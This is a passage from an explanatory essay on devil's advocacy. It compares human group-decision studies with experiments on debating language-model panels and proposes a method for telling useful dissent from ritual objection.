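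Two other studies formed groups whose members actually disagreed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others they had split two to one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent this.

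*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study how groups persist with a failing investment. Participants first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and assigned one member of some groups to play devil's advocate. Over several decisions, groups escalated less when they had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate. An assigned advocate may therefore help a group make use of a disagreement that already exists. Less escalation doesn't by itself mean better judgment, because cutting back is not always the right decision.

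### Evidence in favour of the devil's advocate

Research on business strategy is more favourable to devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary in which Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared consensus groups with groups that used a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative. With either form of organised conflict, the group's recommendations were better than the average of its members' individual recommendations, while consensus groups showed no such gain. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both methods beat expert advice given without conflict.

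Devil's advocacy does not always outperform other methods. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko found that students and experienced managers playing a business game did better long-term planning with dialectical inquiry than with either devil's advocacy or consensus. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate made better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer. They also made worse recommendations when their members had scored low on a measure of complex thinking.

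The strategy research conflicts less with Nemeth's results than it seems to, because the baselines differ. Nemeth mainly compared devil's advocacy with sincere dissent, while the strategy researchers compared it with no organised criticism. A role-played objection can be worse than a sincere one and still be better than none. The procedures also differ, since groups in strategy experiments typically have to revise their plan in response to the critique, whereas Nemeth's participants could read an objection and ignore it.

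Nemeth makes an exception for an exercise at the investment firm Finchwood Capital, described in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After choosing a share to buy, the firm's staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and they must be able to defend it when questioned. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to having a real dissenter, but gives no figures on whether it improved the firm's returns.

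### Qian's debates about opinions

Role-played dissent among agents could fail in the same way, by changing the discussion but not the decision. Qian tested this with panels of two or three agents, using 50 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Same-model panels used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, same-family panels used different GPT-5.6 models, and mixed panels combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines.

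Each agent first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. The agents then replied to one another, for four turns in panels of two and five in panels of three. At each turn, the replying agent got one of three instructions on tone:

- Friendly: look for common ground and concede reasonable points.
- Neutral: no instruction on tone.
- Hostile: look for weaknesses in every position, and agree only if genuinely convinced.

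With each reply, the agent recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now chose. Its peers saw only the reply. The table shows percentages for panels of two. The last column covers all debates because the tone could change from turn to turn.

| Panel | Strong agreement: friendly | Strong agreement: neutral | Strong agreement: hostile | Qualified disagreement: hostile | Final choice same as first |
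|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 94.6 |
| Same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 92.2 |
| Mixed | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 43.7 | 94.5 |

Across panels of both sizes, agents strongly agreed in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3 per cent of hostile ones. The range for neutral replies was 64.7 to 92.4 per cent, so the friendly instruction added little. When told to be hostile, copies mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement, while agents in mixed panels expressed qualified disagreement much more often. Agents reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. A model from another company rated the replies without seeing the agents' labels and chose the same label 82 to 92 per cent of the time, which shows that the labels reflected what the agents wrote.

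In every kind of panel, the agents' final choice matched their first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. One debate on the university question shows how an agent can be hostile without challenging the answer. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement. Terra, which had the hostile instruction, accepted Inkling's conclusion but disputed two of the arguments for it, objecting that some people are better served by vocational training and that the right at stake is equal access to education, not a university place. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer.

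In another test with mixed pairs, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the conclusion it had just read. The table compares the other agent's response with what happened at the same point in the original debates.

| Response of the agent that read the objection | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with the message | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Expressed qualified disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
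| Changed its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

With 300 cases in each condition, the difference in changed options is about four answers and could easily be due to chance. Nemeth's explanation for why role-played dissent fails in people doesn't explain this result, because the agent that received the objection was not told that its peer was playing a role. Qian did not run this test on panels of copies.

### Why opinions stayed put when quiz answers moved

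In the quiz debates of Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o changed about half of their answers after reading their peers' reasoning. Qian's agents, which debated opinion questions, changed about 5 per cent of theirs at each turn. A peer can point out a specific mistake in a quiz answer, such as a wrong step in a calculation. On an opinion question, an agent can accept a good point and still keep its view, because no fact of that kind settles the question.

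The choice of questions also matters. Hao and colleagues used only questions on which the copies had disagreed. Qian's agents strongly agreed with most messages even without an instruction on tone, which suggests that many of them began with the same answer.

The prompts also differed in whether they encouraged agents to change position. Qian's prompt told agents not to change position merely because the program asked them to report it. Requests to reconsider encourage change, and they led the GPT-4o copies to change many answers even without peers.

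Stating an answer may also commit a model to it. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it had chosen an average probability of 45.9 per cent when it had seen only the question, and 93.0 per cent with its own stated answer in the prompt. For Inkling, the figures were 77.7 and 98.7 per cent. Some of the stability in the debates may come from models staying consistent with their own text. This can't be the main reason for the difference from quizzes, because copies in quiz debates usually see their own earlier answers too.

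An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a debate failed. The agent may have had good reasons for its view, or the objection may have been weak, and a survey question has no answer key to show which. If Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, the Church was right to keep its decision. An objection can also weaken confidence in an argument without overturning its conclusion. When Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), the average was 6.76 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after a forced objection. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

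Agents sometimes changed their answer when a peer raised something they had missed. One survey question asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra chose the last option, reasoning that an orientation is not something to judge. Inkling replied that people ordinarily understand the question to be about relationships too, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Qian suggests that agents with the same prompt and knowledge rarely raise points their peers have missed, and recommends giving them different information or tools. HiddenBench supports that advice for cases where agents hold different facts, but Qian did not test it on opinions.

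### How groups of copies differ from groups of people

Lessons from human groups apply to copies only as far as the two behave alike. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared human and language-model groups on a logic puzzle. The player sees four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and chooses which cards to turn over to test it. The right choice for this rule is every card showing a vowel or an odd number, but many people get it wrong.

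Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle in an online chat and replayed each discussion with copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each copy received one person's first answer and an instruction to defend it. In the 45 groups where every person had posted a message, 51.1 per cent of the human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85.2 per cent for the copies in the model's chat mode and 95.6 per cent in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this subset after seeing the results, but a comparison of 98 groups based on the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps.

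A control in which the copies could not see one another's messages shows how much of this agreement came from the exchange. The table gives percentages for all 100 groups.

| Mode | Unanimous: no peers | Unanimous: with peers | Unanimous and wrong: no peers | Unanimous and wrong: with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 31.0 | 87.0 | 4.7 | 32.0 |
| Reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

In chat mode, peers caused most of the agreement, and much of the agreement they added was on a wrong answer. The reasoning copies mostly found the right answer without peers, perhaps because the puzzle is famous. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning copies were still unanimous in 98.7 per cent of groups, but 74.0 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

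The copies also often abandoned their assigned positions. Even with a reminder at every turn, only 34.6 per cent of the chat copies and 17.1 per cent of the reasoning copies kept theirs throughout. Instructing the chat copies to defend their positions cut unanimity among them from 98.7 to 81.7 per cent, but adding the reminder did not reduce it further. A copy may drop its objection after a few messages unless the program prevents it, whereas an official whose job is to object is unlikely to do so.

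About 20 per cent of the people never posted a message, compared with 0.2 per cent of the copies. One purpose of an official dissenter is to bring out doubts that people are keeping to themselves. This matters less among copies because they rarely stay silent. Their dissent is more likely to disappear because they change their answers.

Shao found the opposite on a question of opinion. In a replay of a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had. The test had only 20 people in five groups, but the pattern matches the contrast between Qian's debates and the quiz studies. Copies seem to agree too readily on puzzles and change their opinions too little, so results from one kind of question don't reliably predict results from the other.

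These differences are partly a matter of degree, because people follow majorities too. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. In the panels of copies that Batra and colleagues studied, a two-to-one majority prevailed in 73 to 83 per cent of the debates that became unanimous. Juries are larger and often have more lopsided majorities, so the figures don't show which group is more conformist.

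### What each remedy supplies

The next table compares the three remedies with the four features of the institution. It adds conviction, which Nemeth's experiments suggest matters in people.

| Feature | Copies told to disagree | Mixed panels | Judges and other arbiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Only if the developer gives the dissenter other documents or tools | Different training, but many shared errors | A program test adds evidence, while a model that only reads the debate adds another opinion |
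| Protection | No penalty for objecting, but the copy may give way | The same, and the majority can outvote the dissenter | The debaters cannot outvote an arbiter |
| Duty to answer | Only if the prompts require a reply to each objection | Only if the prompts require it | A judge can count a missing reply against a side |
| Power to delay | None if the vote follows a fixed number of rounds | None | Some arbiters can withhold an answer or send it to a person |
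| Conviction | None, unless the copy's own first answer was different | Present when a model's own first answer is different | Not needed to weigh the arguments |

No single remedy has all the features, but a developer can combine several. Running a program test before discussion provides evidence while the vote is still open, and a rule for withholding answers makes it possible to delay. Panels of different models come closest to sincere dissent, because a model may disagree without being told to. A copy can also disagree unprompted, but its minority answer may only reflect chance in sampling.

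The strongest argument for using a copy as the dissenter is that it has no career or friendships to damage by disagreeing. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, note that people who play devil's advocate can end up disliked or isolated, and may argue weakly for points they don't believe. A developer can also have a copy object to every decision.

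An objection can be correct even if it is insincere. If a critic finds an input that makes a program crash, the program is faulty whatever the critic's reasons for looking. Some of the useful critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues worked this way. Nemeth's results concern objections that stimulate people's thinking, an effect that may depend on sincerity, but a crashing input shows that the program is faulty even if it doesn't stimulate anyone's thinking.

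But without a social risk, an objection no longer shows that the objector takes the problem seriously, as it does when a person risks a job to object. An agent that objects to everything gives no such sign, and a copy that has read the same prompt as its peers often has no new facts to offer either. The other agents can also acknowledge the objection politely and vote as they would have anyway, much as Johnson's officials did with Ball.

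Experiments in which an AI agent challenges people suggest that devil's advocacy can help, but that its effect is hard to measure. Han and Martelaro had 45 design students improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Some students reviewed their own proposals unaided, some followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an agent that raised such conflicts as objections. Students with either form of help reconsidered more and made more improvements than those who worked unaided. Those who faced the agent also generated and discarded more ideas than those with written prompts. Part of the benefit therefore came from thinking about objections, which students could do without an opponent.

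Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, added a GPT-4o devil's advocate to the chats of 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. It posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, but how safe members felt speaking up did not change significantly. The researchers had no independent measure of whether the decisions improved, and greater satisfaction is weak evidence that they did, because a ritual with no effect on the decision could also make people feel that they had considered both sides.

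### A test of function against ritual

Dissent has a function if it adds information or changes decisions in the right direction, beyond what the agents would do without it. It is a ritual if the agents object, reply and then reach the same decisions. A developer can distinguish the two by starting from one set of saved first answers to questions with a known answer key and running four conditions:

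1. The agents revise without seeing any peer.
2. They hold an ordinary debate.
3. They hold a debate in which one agent must object.
4. They hold the same debate, but the assigned agent's messages are replaced by equally long objections to a different question.

The last condition shows whether the content of the objection matters or whether any message of disagreement would have the same effect.

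The developer can measure the information that objections add by asking readers who don't know the experimental condition whether each objection contains a relevant fact, counterexample or step of reasoning that no first answer included, and then checking whether it is correct. This part of the test also works for opinions, which have no answer key. An objection may pass it without changing any vote, for example by showing a person reading the debate a risk that the panel dismissed.

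To measure decisions, let w be the share of first votes that are wrong. Let a be the rate at which debate with a dissenter corrects them, and b the rate at which it spoils right ones. If a₀ and b₀ are the same rates in the no-peer control, the gain in accuracy is

w(a − a₀) − (1 − w)(b − b₀).

Suppose that 20 per cent of first votes are wrong. Revising alone corrects 10 per cent of these and spoils 3 per cent of the right ones, while debate with a dissenter corrects 30 per cent and spoils 8 per cent. Debate with a dissenter changes whether the vote is right on 12.4 per cent of questions, compared with 4.4 per cent for revising alone, but accuracy is the same because the extra corrections and the extra errors each amount to 4 per cent of questions. If the debate spoiled only 4 per cent of the right votes, accuracy would be 3.2 percentage points higher than with revising alone. Comparing the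 result with ordinary debate would then show how much of the gain came from assigning a dissenter.

This calculation distinguishes ritual dissent from dissent that is active but useless. In ritual dissent, a and b stay close to their rates in the control, however fiercely the agents argue. Qian's forced objections seem to be ritual, since they came with much more expressed disagreement but almost no additional changes of answer. However, we can't tell from opinion questions whether the agents ignored good objections or only weak ones.

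The developer can test whether agents respond to the merits of an objection by writing two objections to each first answer. One would identify a real mistake or omission, and the other would be equally long and confident but unsound. Agents that respond only to the sound objections are using the dissent well. If they give way to both kinds equally often, they are reacting to the disagreement itself, and if they give way to neither, the dissent is only a formality. Repeating the test while telling the agents that the objector is playing an assigned role would show whether copies, like Nemeth's participants, discount an argument when they know someone asked for it.
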